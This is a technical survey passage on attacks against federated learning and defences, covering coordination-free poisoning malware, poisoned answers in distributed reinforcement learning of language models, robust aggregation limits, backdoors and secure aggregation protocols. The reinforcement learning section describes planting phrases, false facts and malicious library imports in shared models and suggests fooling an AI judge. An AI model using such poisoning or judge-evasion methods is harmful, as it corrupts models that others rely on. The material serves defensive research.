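One reason for doubting large attacks on phones is that thousands of hacked devices would have to coordinate, and security software might notice the traffic. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, designed an attack that needs no coordination. They imagine malware that infects many phones, waits until the phone takes part in training, and then does the following:

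1. It computes an honest update from the phone's own data.
2. It looks at how much the shared model changed in earlier rounds, and uses this to estimate how far an update can stray without standing out.
3. It pushes the honest update that far in the opposite direction and sends the result.

If the honest update has length 1 and the estimated distance is 3, an infected phone sends an update of length 2 in the opposite direction. Honest updates tend to point in a similar direction, so the infected phones' updates also tend to agree, without any communication between the phones. The attack doesn't require knowing which defence the server uses.

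Mouri and colleagues tested the XFED attack on six datasets, usually with 20% of participants dishonest. On MNIST, XFED reduced the model's accuracy from about 95% by 81 percentage points when the server simply averaged the participants' updates, and by 12 when it took their median. The best defence, FLTrust, limited the loss to 7 points. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset, which the server may not have. With only 5% of participants dishonest, XFED could still defeat five of the other defences on MNIST.

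Mouri and colleagues explicitly reject the view that plain averaging is good enough for real systems. But they usually assume that attackers control 20% of participants, which is 2,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow. XFED makes a large group of hacked phones easier to run, but it doesn't make the phones easier to infect. To control 20% of a billion phones, an attacker would still have to infect 200 million. The two papers also measure damage differently. Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the last 10% of rounds, so an attack that ruins the model late in training counts fully in their results but may not count at all in those of Shejwalkar and colleagues.

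XFED is more worrying for small federations because it shows that dishonest participants can do great harm without knowing about one another. Their attacks can therefore have a joint effect even under a threat model that rules out collusion.

### Does the argument hold for open federations?

The case for phones being safe relies on conditions that open federations often lack.

In a small federation, even one dishonest participant is a larger share than the limits proposed for federations of phones. At least 70 identities trained the language model Covenant-72B. One of 70 is 1.4%, which is 140 times the 0.01% limit for model poisoning. In a federation of ten hospitals, one is 10%, and Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves found that data poisoning could get past norm bounding at about that level.

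**Random selection does little to prevent model replacement.** An attacker needs only one round to replace the model. If 10 of 100 participants are dishonest and each round uses 10 participants, about 67% of rounds include at least one dishonest participant. Selection is a bigger obstacle to attacks that need several rounds in a row. Chen and colleagues point out that a participant with a 10% chance of selection has only a 0.001% chance of taking part in five consecutive rounds. But many small federations use everyone in every round, so selection doesn't limit attackers there.

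Dishonest participants in an open federation avoid the expense of breaking into the machines because they already own them. Their main cost is joining, which was expensive for Covenant-72B but is cheap if an ordinary computer is enough.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that each participant is a separate device or organisation and that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. They say that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it uses federated learning. If anyone can join, there may be nobody who can keep fake accounts out, and one attacker can then make up a large share of the participants.

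Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that data poisoning had no effect in federations of banks and hospitals, even with plain averaging. They consider model poisoning unlikely there because the members have contracts and professionally run computers. Those reasons apply to the three US laboratories described earlier, but not to anonymous strangers.

Their conclusion is convincing for a large phone federation that limits the length of updates, at least for general damage to accuracy. They didn't test backdoors. For a small or permissionless federation, it is sensible to plan for a dishonest share of 10% or 20%, so the experiments that assume such shares are relevant there.

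### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Some open federations now train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Participants can share this work by exchanging the model's answers, which are short pieces of text, instead of large model updates. A dishonest participant then can't send the others an arbitrary update, but it can send them a poisoned answer.

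Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and a simple program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if the final result and the format are correct and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

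where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and answers with a negative score less likely.

Every word of an answer gets the same score, which dishonest participants can exploit. Suppose 6 of a group's 12 answers are correct, and correct answers score +1 while wrong ones score −1. If a dishonest participant wrote 3 of the correct answers and put "All hail to the thief" in each, training rewards that phrase as much as the arithmetic, and honest participants' models learn to repeat it.

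In the experiments, one of four participants was dishonest, and all of them trained small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights on maths or programming problems. Blagoev and colleagues tried four attacks and two defences:

| Attack | Effect on honest participants' models | Probability check | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% success within 40 training steps | Stops it | Stops it |
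| Write that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Fails | Works only after about 50 steps |
| Import the attacker's software library into programs | Over 50% success | Stops it | Stops it |
| Submit needlessly long but correct answers | Answers more than double in length | Fails | Fails |

The library attack had the lowest success rate but may be the most dangerous. The attacker can keep the library harmless during training and add malicious code once people are using the model. Sabotage through long answers is subtler and makes the finished model more expensive to run.

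Blagoev and colleagues retested two attacks while withholding the correct answers from participants, and both still worked. The attacker had the model solve each problem several times and used the most common result as the answer. An attack's success also depends on how the federation divides the work. If each participant answers its own set of questions, a dishonest one controls whole groups of answers. In that setup, the false-arithmetic attack worked almost as well with a smaller share of dishonest participants. If everyone contributes a few answers to every question, attacks fail when the dishonest share is very low.

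The probability check relies on all participants having the same model. They run each incoming answer through it and reject the answer if any word fragment isn't among the 50 to which the model gives the highest probability at that point. An irrelevant phrase fails this test. But "5" passes after "2 + 2 =" because a small model gives it a high enough probability, and the long answers pass because the model itself generated them.

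The judge is a larger language model, with 14 billion weights, that checks each answer for mistakes or malicious content. It let through about 4% of answers with the irrelevant phrase when it reasoned step by step, and 86% when it didn't. It also accepted only about 75% of good solutions. A judge with 32 billion weights accepted 96% of good solutions but let through 37% of answers with the irrelevant phrase, perhaps because it mainly checked the maths.

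Blagoev and colleagues suggest countering long answers with a length limit suited to the task. They also suggest that participants publish their random seeds, so that others with the same model and exactly reproducible software can regenerate every answer, which would expose inserted text. Publishing seeds would stop the long answers only if participants can't choose their own, since an attacker could otherwise try many seeds and submit the longest correct answer.

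None of the attackers in these experiments tried to get around the defences. Blagoev and colleagues expect that some could, for example by adding text to an answer to make the judge approve it.

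## How many dishonest participants can robust aggregation withstand?

A plain average lets a single participant dictate the result, so researchers have designed aggregation rules that limit how far a dishonest minority can move the shared model. Suppose five honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one weight, and two attackers send −59. The mean is about −16, while the median (the middle value when sorted) is 0.9.

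If the attackers send 0.8 instead of −59, the median is still 0.9, because it depends on how many values lie on each side of the middle, not on how far away they are. Attackers can therefore have the same effect on the median with inconspicuous values as with extreme ones.

### The main rules

Let $g_i$ be participant $i$'s update, $n$ the number of participants in the round and $f$ the number of dishonest ones. The coordinate-wise median treats every weight $j$ separately:

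$$\text{Median}[j] = \text{median}(g_1[j], \ldots, g_n[j]).$$

The server doesn't need to know anything in advance to use it. The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. It drops the $m$ smallest and $m$ largest values and averages the rest:

$$\text{TrimmedMean}[j] = \frac{1}{n-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n-m} g_{(i)}[j],$$

where $g_{(i)}[j]$ is the $i$-th smallest value. The server has to guess the number of attackers, because if $m$ is smaller than $f$, an extreme value can get through. If $m$ is too large, the rule throws away honest work.

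Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in the paper that proved averages unsafe, picks one whole update. It gives each update a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $g_i$, and selects the update with the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. As *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) points out, both versions require the maximum number of attackers in advance. Krum's guarantee also requires $n > 2f + 2$, and the server has to compare every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 phones.

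Norm clipping, the "norm bounding" of the previous section, shortens any update longer than a limit $M$ and then takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right).$$

The server has to choose $M$. With FLTrust, the server instead trains on a small dataset that it trusts and gets its own update, $g_0$. It gives each participant a trust score $S_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$, which is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are at least 90 degrees apart. It then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them by trust:

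$$\frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i.$$

FLTrust doesn't require a limit on the number of attackers, but the trusted data has to be clean and similar to what the participants hold.

In the example, where the honest average is 1.0, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Attackers send −59 | Attackers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −16.1 | 0.94 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
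| Trimmed mean, $m = 2$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Krum, $f = 2$ | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 0.8 |
| Norm clipping, $M = 1.2$ | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| FLTrust, $g_0 = 1.0$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Krum does worse against the inconspicuous attack. The attackers and the lowest honest participant all send 0.8, so these three updates are one another's closest neighbours and get the best score. FLTrust's perfect result is partly an artefact of using a single weight. The direction of one number is just its sign, so the rule copies the size of the server's update, whether or not that size is right.

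### Why no rule survives a dishonest half

Suppose five of ten participants send +1, the other five send −1, and the server doesn't know which group is honest. It receives the same ten numbers in either case, so any aggregation rule gives the same answer in both, and that answer is at least 1 away from the honest value in one of them. If the two groups are a million apart, the error in one case is at least half a million.

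The server needs outside information, such as a trusted dataset, to get past this limit. An operator who hands out public text can easily compute a reference update, but a company that coordinates hospitals may not have any patient records to train on.

The limit applies to the share of dishonest participants in each round. As calculated earlier, when 20% of a federation's participants are dishonest, they can still make up half of those selected for some rounds.

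### When honest participants differ

The argument above assumed that honest participants agree, so half of all participants had to be dishonest to defeat the aggregation. When honest participants disagree, fewer attackers are enough. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a participant whose update looks "weird". The participant may be an attacker or, say, the only hospital that treats a rare disease. Discarding the update may lose valuable information, but keeping it may let an attacker corrupt the result.

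They turned this argument into a lower bound. Let $\delta$ be the dishonest share and $\zeta^2$ a limit on the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which

$$\text{expected final loss} - \text{best possible loss} \;\ge\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta \zeta^2}{\mu}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of". Doubling the number of attackers doubles the unavoidable error, and doubling the distance between honest participants quadruples it. Longer training doesn't reduce this error. The proof uses smooth, bowl-shaped (strongly convex) loss functions, which are simpler than those of neural networks. The result applies to the worst case for a given amount of disagreement.

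Under those assumptions, differing data increases the error but the limit stays at one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that the limit itself can fall. They objected that a fixed cap on disagreement is unrealistic and doesn't even hold in general for least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a line to data. They therefore let disagreement grow with the size of the overall gradient. If $H$ is the set of honest participants, $L_i$ the loss of participant $i$ and $L_H$ the average honest loss, they assume that

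$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_H\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2.$$

$G$ covers the disagreement that remains even at the best model, and $B$ sets how fast disagreement can grow away from it. If the average loss is smooth and strongly convex, an algorithm can guarantee a final loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

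With $B = 0$ the limit is one half, as before. It falls to a third with $B^2 = 1$, a quarter with $B^2 = 2$ and a tenth with $B^2 = 8$. The error also rises steeply as the number of attackers approaches the limit. With 100 participants and $B^2 = 2$, the middle fraction in the second formula is 0.17 for 10 attackers, 1 for 20 and 6 for 24.

The proof again compares two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose that three of ten participants are dishonest. Three participants' data pull the model strongly towards one point, another three pull it strongly towards a second point, and the remaining four pull it only weakly towards the second. Either group of three could be the attackers. The other four are honest in both situations, but their pull is too weak to settle the outcome. Whichever model the server chooses will be bad for the honest participants in one of the two situations.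 A threat model that allows up to half of the participants to be malicious, such as that of Lesaignoux and colleagues, is therefore too optimistic when honest updates differ a lot.

Allouah and colleagues saw a similar effect in an experiment with handwritten digits. Each participant had examples of only one digit, and the attackers reversed the sign of their updates. With ten honest participants, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) withstood three attackers but failed with four or more, when attackers made up more than a quarter of the total.

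The outlook is better when the model is large enough to fit everybody's data at once, because honest participants then agree at the best model and $G = 0$. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best model despite attackers if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the rule. This condition is demanding: if $c = 1$ and 10% of participants are dishonest, $B^2$ has to be below 1/6. Allouah and colleagues' analysis suggests that an ideal rule could tolerate $B^2$ up to 8 in the same case, but they didn't know of any rule that achieves this.

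This matters less for federations that pool computing power, where participants train on shuffled public text. Shuffling keeps honest updates similar, so the limit on the share of dishonest participants stays close to one half.

### The cost to participants with rare data

Robust rules can harm honest participants with unusual data even when nobody attacks. If six participants send −1 and five send +1, the average is about −0.09, but the median is −1, the same as if the five had sent nothing.

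Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with 20 honest participants and a set of handwritten digits in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every participant had a similar mix of digits, all the aggregation rules reached about 98% accuracy. When the researchers divided the data by digit, the median reached only 80%, because the model learned only the most common digits.

They also designed a "mimic" attack, in which all the attackers copy one honest participant. No filter can single out the copies as fake, since they are identical to a real update, but they give that participant's data too much influence. In the test of this attack, the digits were equally common and 5 of 25 participants were dishonest. The table shows accuracy in both experiments, with the data divided by digit:

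| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The plain mean did best against the mimic attack. Centred clipping, which the next part explains, came close.

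One problem with the median is that its worst-case error doesn't shrink when there are fewer attackers. According to Allouah and colleagues, the trimmed mean's squared error does shrink, in proportion to the dishonest share. This makes sense because a server that expects fewer attackers trims fewer values.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages resemble one another more than the original updates did, so the rule is less likely to ignore rare data. But one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. With groups of two, 5 attackers among 25 participants can corrupt 5 of the 13 averages, which raises the dishonest share of the rule's inputs from 20% to 38%.

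*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping sometimes fails to make the averages more alike, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead, which replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it. This helps, but the four rules above that failed when more than a quarter of participants were dishonest, in the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, already used it.

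A model's overall accuracy can hide the harm to rare data. Khan and colleagues trained a photo classifier with the trimmed mean on data in which one of ten classes had ten times as many examples as each of the others. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, with 64% for the common class and an average of about 23% for the other nine. In another test, 300 participants each had samples of their own handwriting. An attack reduced the shared model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most participants got less than 66% on their own data. Only two of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed reported results for individual participants.

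### Attacks that build up over many rounds

Momentum counters attacks like that of Baruch and colleagues, in which a small bias accumulates from round to round. Each participant sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one, which leaves attackers less random variation to hide behind:

$$m_i^{t} = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^{t}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages over roughly ten rounds and reduces random variation to about 23% of its original size. In the earlier example, 20% of participants reversed the direction of training by staying one standard deviation (0.1) below the honest average of +0.01. With momentum, the standard deviation is only 0.023, so attackers who want to be equally inconspicuous can send no less than −0.013. The overall average is then

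$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times (-0.013) \approx +0.005,$$

and the weight moves in the right direction at about half speed.

Momentum reduces the variation that comes from drawing different examples in each round, but not the variation caused by lasting differences between participants' data. Like other defences that rely on information from past rounds, it also doesn't suit phones.

In centred clipping, the server also uses history. It starts from the previous round's result, $v$, and limits how far each participant can move it:

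$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

Under this rule, no participant can move the result by more than $\tau/n$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the rule works with up to 10% dishonest participants and recommend it for practical use. However, the server has to choose $\tau$, and the right value depends on how much honest updates vary.

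Other defences use participants' past updates to identify attackers. FLDetector predicts each participant's next update from earlier ones and expels participants whose updates repeatedly stray from the prediction. Khan and colleagues defeated it by having the attackers compute the same prediction and submit updates close to it. In one test on handwritten digits, with 20% of participants dishonest, FLDetector missed every attacker and expelled 45% of the honest participants.

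Attackers can also behave well in some rounds to earn trust. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who decide separately in each round whether to poison their update. A rule with a fixed cut-off may then discard honest updates when few attackers poison theirs and let poisoned updates through when many do. The proposed method compares all updates with those of at least two participants whom the server knows to be honest. A group of hospitals could probably agree on two such members, but it is hard to see who could vouch for anyone in a permissionless federation.

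### How the rules fare in tests

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can design an update to get past it. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) reports that coordinated participants who knew the rule defeated both Krum and the trimmed mean, though it acknowledges that controlling several participants and knowing the rule are demanding requirements. If an open federation publishes its code, an attacker can easily learn the rule.

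Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean against such attackers, who controlled 20% of the participants and could see every honest update. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST's handwritten digits and by up to 50% on CIFAR10's photos. On pictures of clothing, accuracy fell from at least 86% to 80% when participants' data differed moderately, and from at least 86% to 59% when it differed strongly. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 51%.

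Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 17 defences under the same conditions. In the runs below, 4 of 20 participants were dishonest. The figures are average accuracies over eight attacks, including one designed to get past Krum. "Similar" and "different" describe the participants' data. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the outliers along it.

| Rule | MNIST, similar | MNIST, different | CIFAR10, similar | CIFAR10, different |
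|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75.1% | 56.5% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1% | 48.8% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 45.8% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Krum with bucketing | 45.9% | 29.5% | 54.3% | 44.7% |
| Centred clipping | 84.7% | 62.4% | 67.3% | 64.1% |
| DnC | 97.6% | 74.5% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

Krum and the trimmed mean were no better than a plain mean on MNIST. When the participants' MNIST data differed, only FLTrust stayed above 90%. This fits the theory, since FLTrust is the only rule in the table that uses outside information. The ranking was different on CIFAR10, where DnC did slightly better.

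The poor results with bucketing conflict with those of Karimireddy and colleagues. One likely reason is that too many groups contained an attacker for Krum to work reliably. Even with groups of two, four attackers among 20 participants land in four different groups about 69% of the time. Krum then receives four bad inputs out of ten, but its guarantee covers at most three. Centred clipping also did less well than its designers' experiments suggest, perhaps because its limit $\tau$ didn't suit these tasks.

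Zhang and colleagues also raised the share of dishonest participants from 10% to 48% on MNIST. Accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum but only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. At 48%, 24 of the 50 participants were dishonest, one more than Krum's guarantee allows.

**Defences against general damage don't necessarily stop backdoors.** Zhang and colleagues ran seven attacks, most of them backdoors, against the same defences on CIFAR10, again with 4 of 20 participants dishonest. With a plain mean, the attacks succeeded 42% to 56% of the time on average, depending on how much the data differed. The median (52% to 59%) and norm clipping (53% to 58%) gave no protection, and FLTrust (about 45%) gave little. Krum reduced the success rate to 8% to 11%, although it had been one of the weaker defences against general damage on MNIST.

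Averaging results over several attacks overstates how well a defence works, because a real attacker will pick the attack that works best. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a testing library that reports the worst result across the attacks a researcher selects. The library can also tune some attacks by searching for the strength that pushes the combined update furthest from the honest average. In one test with two attackers and ten honest participants with very different data, the trimmed mean held up well against a tuned version of the attack by Baruch and colleagues but did poorly against two others. The worst-case result can still overstate the defence's performance, since it uses the best accuracy the model reached at any point under each attack.

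Large phone federations may be better off without most of these rules. In the word-predictor test by Khan and colleagues, attackers did serious damage to a plain average when they made up 20% of participants, but none when they made up less than 2%. If attackers are that rare, a rule that discards unusual updates could easily harm people with rare data more than the attackers would.

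## Can updates be hidden from the aggregator and still be checked?

Most robust rules compare participants' updates with one another, which an aggregator cannot do if secure aggregation shows it only their sum. In the earlier example, the clinics' values of 4, 7 and 9 have a total of 20 and a median of 7. Values of 0, 0 and 20 have the same total but a median of 0, so nobody can work out the median from the total.

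The two techniques also rest on opposite threat models. Robust aggregation protects the model from a dishonest minority of participants, and relies on the aggregator to read every update and apply the rule. Secure aggregation protects the data from the aggregator, and relies on most participants not to help it remove the masks. If the aggregator is curious and some participants are malicious, the masks still protect the data but also hide who sent a harmful update.

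A federation that trains on public text can leave updates visible, which avoids the conflict between hiding updates and checking them. One that trains on private data could run a robust aggregation rule as a cryptographic computation among all participants, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes the overhead as prohibitive. Designs with less overhead use a simpler rule, add servers or reveal slightly more than the sum of the updates.

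### Proving that an update is small

Norm clipping is easier to combine with secure aggregation because it looks at one update at a time. A participant can shorten its own update and prove in zero knowledge that the result is within the limit. RoFL adds such proofs to the masking protocol:

1. The server announces a limit on the length of updates.
2. Each participant shortens its update if necessary and commits to every entry, using its masks as the random numbers in the commitments.
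3. It attaches a proof that the committed update is within the limit.
4. The server checks the proofs, and discards the updates of participants whose proofs fail.
5. The server removes the combined masks from the total, after checking that they match the ones in the commitments.

The check in the last step closes a gap in the original protocol, which didn't guarantee a correct total if participants lied about their masks. Clinic C should add −10 to its value of 9 and send −1. If it adds 990 instead, it sends 999 and the total becomes 1,020 instead of 20. A proof that C's value was only 9 would still be true, but it wouldn't reveal the false mask.

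RoFL keeps updates private even from a malicious server that colludes with a limited share of the participants. Its protection against malicious participants works only if the server follows the protocol.

The proofs are short but slow to produce. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), proof size grows with the logarithm of the number of weights, while the time to create and check a proof grows in proportion to the number of weights. Going from a million weights to a billion makes the proof about 50% longer but takes a thousand times as much work to create and check. Each weight also needs its own commitment, so the total message size still grows with the number of weights.

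Two later systems, EIFFeL and ACORN, also check hidden updates with a single server. EIFFeL has the other participants do part of the checking, and works only if more than two-thirds of them are honest. ACORN leaves the checking to the server and greatly reduces message size.

### What a norm bound stops and what it lets through

Suppose ten participants train a model with two weights. Honest participants all send (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the limit is 1.5. Attackers want to push the model in the opposite direction:

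| Attackers | Each sends | Length | Within the limit? | Average if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−60, −80) | 100 | No | (−5.46, −7.28) |
| 1 | (−0.9, −1.2) | 1.5 | Yes | (0.45, 0.60) |
| 4 | (−0.9, −1.2) | 1.5 | Yes | (0, 0) |
| 5 | (−0.9, −1.2) | 1.5 | Yes | (−0.15, −0.20) |

The limit prevents one attacker from taking over the model, but that attacker can still slow training by a quarter. Four attackers can stop it, and in practice fewer would be enough, because honest updates partly cancel each other out.

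A norm bound stops some backdoors and not others, depending on whether honest participants have data similar to the backdoor's inputs. Suppose a round has 30 participants, the limit is again 1.5, and a backdoor requires moving the model by 3 in some direction. One attacker can move the average by 1.5/30 = 0.05 per round. If no honest update counteracts this, the attacker succeeds after 60 rounds. But if honest updates undo 10% of the accumulated change each round, the change levels off at 0.5, and getting past 3 would take seven attackers in every round.

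Lycklama and colleagues observed this pattern in experiments on handwritten digits, with 30 of 3,383 participants per round, and on CIFAR10 photos, with 40 of 100. A suitable limit stopped a single attacker from planting a backdoor in one round by scaling up its update, even when the attacker knew the limit and adapted to it.

They then let one attacker take part in every round, with the limit still in force. Backdoors for common inputs, such as classifying a 7 as a 1, worked less than 10% of the time. Backdoors for rare inputs, such as classifying a Southwest Airlines plane as a truck, reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on the photos. Attackers could also make a common input rare by adding an unusual pattern of pixels to it.

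Even the common backdoors worked when there were more attackers. On the digits, the success rate rose from close to zero with two attackers among the 30 participants in a round to above 50% with eight.

Lycklama and colleagues consider such repeated participation unlikely in a large federation of phones, but random selection gives no protection in a small federation where everyone participates in every round.

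The server also has to choose the limit without seeing the updates, and the limit must be low enough to restrain attackers without slowing training. Lycklama and colleagues have participants report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. The server doesn't have to verify these reports, because a minority of liars can shift the median only within the range of honest lengths. The reports reveal the length of every update, which the researchers consider a minor leak.

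### Splitting updates between servers

With two or more servers, participants can split each value into random-looking shares. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (VDAF), specify a modern version of Prio, a system from 2017 that works this way. In this example, numbers wrap round to zero at 100:

| Clinic | Value | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
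|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 91 | 13 |
| B | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| C | 9 | 30 | 79 |
| Total | 20 | 83 | 37 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The two totals add up to 120, which wraps round to 20. Neither server can learn anything about a clinic's value from its own share alone, but the two servers could recover the value by pooling their shares.

The shares of a forbidden value look just as random as those of a permitted one. Participants therefore attach a proof, also split into shares, that their value is in the permitted range. To prove that a number is between 0 and 7, for instance, a participant can write it as three binary digits and show that each digit $b$ satisfies

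$$b(b-1) = 0,$$

which is true only for 0 and 1. The servers can add shares without communicating, but multiplying them takes extra work. The participant therefore supplies the products, encoded as a polynomial, and the servers test the polynomial at a random point that the participant couldn't predict. They exchange short messages and learn only whether the value is valid.

The same method can check every entry of a long list, so it could limit each weight in a model update. ELSA, another two-server system, applies range proofs to federated learning and has the servers cross-check each other.

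### How many aggregators have to be honest?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is turning these ideas into a common protocol. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (DAP; Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) describes how messages pass between participants, two aggregators and a collector, who receives the result. Draft 20, dated 21 October 2026, is intended to become a standard. The working group has reached consensus, but the text still needs revision. DAP relies on VDAF for the cryptography. VDAF reached draft 22 in August 2026 and is meant to be an informational document rather than a standard.

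DAP is a good model for a threat model because it says separately what each property requires:

| Property | What holds | Whom the attacker may control | Honest aggregators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The attacker learns nothing about honest participants' values except what the total reveals | The collector, some participants and one aggregator | One of two |
| Correctness | The total includes the honest values and, at most, valid values from the attacker's participants | Some participants | Both |
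| Delivery of a result | No guarantee | – | – |

A single dishonest aggregator can therefore falsify the result, though it can't read anyone's data. In the example above, server 2 could announce 43 instead of 37, and the total would become 26. Barnes and colleagues warn that nobody would detect this.

Adding aggregators improves privacy but makes a correct result less certain. Suppose each aggregator has an independent 10% chance of being dishonest. With two aggregators, privacy fails 1% of the time and correctness fails 19% of the time. VDAF's version of Prio allows more than two, and with three the figures are 0.1% and 27%. But the chances may not be independent. Geoghegan and colleagues point out that if both aggregators store unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, that company can recombine them.

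Among the protocol's limits, both drafts list that it can check whether a value is valid but not whether it is true. A survey of people's heights that accepts 80 to 250 cm would reject a claim of 400 cm but accept a false claim of 250 cm. If 100 honest people average 170 cm, ten such false claims raise the average to about 177 cm.

In one of DAP's modes, the leading aggregator chooses which reports to combine, and it could expose a participant by choosing only that participant's reports. DAP sets a minimum number of reports, but that alone doesn't protect a participant who sent all of them. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that each aggregator check how many different participants contributed, which requires authenticating them. They leave authentication optional because many apps don't ask users to log in.

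DAP's short summary of correctness describes the result as a total over honest participants only, which leaves out the attacker's own valid values. The table uses VDAF's more careful wording, which matches what the protocol can achieve.

### Running a full filter on hidden updates

Range checks still don't compare updates with one another. Two servers can make these comparisons on shares, but they have to exchange messages for each multiplication. For $n$ participants and $d$ weights, computing the distance between every pair of updates takes on the order of $n^2d$ multiplications. With 32 participants there are 496 pairs, so comparing updates to an image classifier with 11 million weights takes about 5.5 billion multiplications.

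*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier design of this kind took 14,840 seconds, about four hours, for one round with a classifier of this size and 32 participants. The paper's own system, ABBR, first compresses each update to a much shorter list of numbers. To do this, both servers generate the same random matrix and multiply their shares by it, without exchanging messages. They then compare the short lists, decide which participants to reject, and add up the full updates of the rest. The number of multiplications needed for the distances falls to the order of $n^2 \log n$ and no longer depends on the size of the model.

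Compression makes the distances approximate, so a malicious update may go undetected. ABBR therefore also limits the length of the updates it accepts. The servers should keep the compression matrix secret until participants have submitted their updates. Otherwise, an attacker could use it to put harmful changes where the compression would discard them.

ABBR assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious and that the two servers follow the protocol and never collude.

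### Comparing small groups

Servers can also reveal the summed updates of small groups and look for groups that stand out. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *DSFL* after finding a flaw in LSFL, an earlier two-server system.

In LSFL, a participant adds random noise to its update for one server and subtracts the same noise for the other, so the average of the two shares is the true update. Suppose clinics A and B hold 4 and 7. A sends 24 to server 1 and −16 to server 2, and B sends −28 to server 1 and 42 to server 2. To help find outliers, server 2 halves each share it received, subtracts the overall average of 6.7, and sends server 1 the results, which are −14.7 for A and 14.3 for B.

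If A secretly tells server 1 that its other share was −16, server 1 can calculate B's other share:

$$2 \times (14.3 + 14.7) - 16 = 42.$$

The average of −28 and 42 is 7, which is B's private value. One dishonest participant can expose everyone this way, even if the two servers never collude.

DSFL replaces these individual differences with group sums. With ten participants, server 1 forms one group of all ten and six overlapping groups of three. Server 2 learns each group's sum and measures how far the group's average is from the overall average. A participant's score is the total of these distances across its groups. The servers keep the participants whose scores are closest to the median, for example eight out of ten. Participants who are repeatedly left out lose credits and eventually have to leave.

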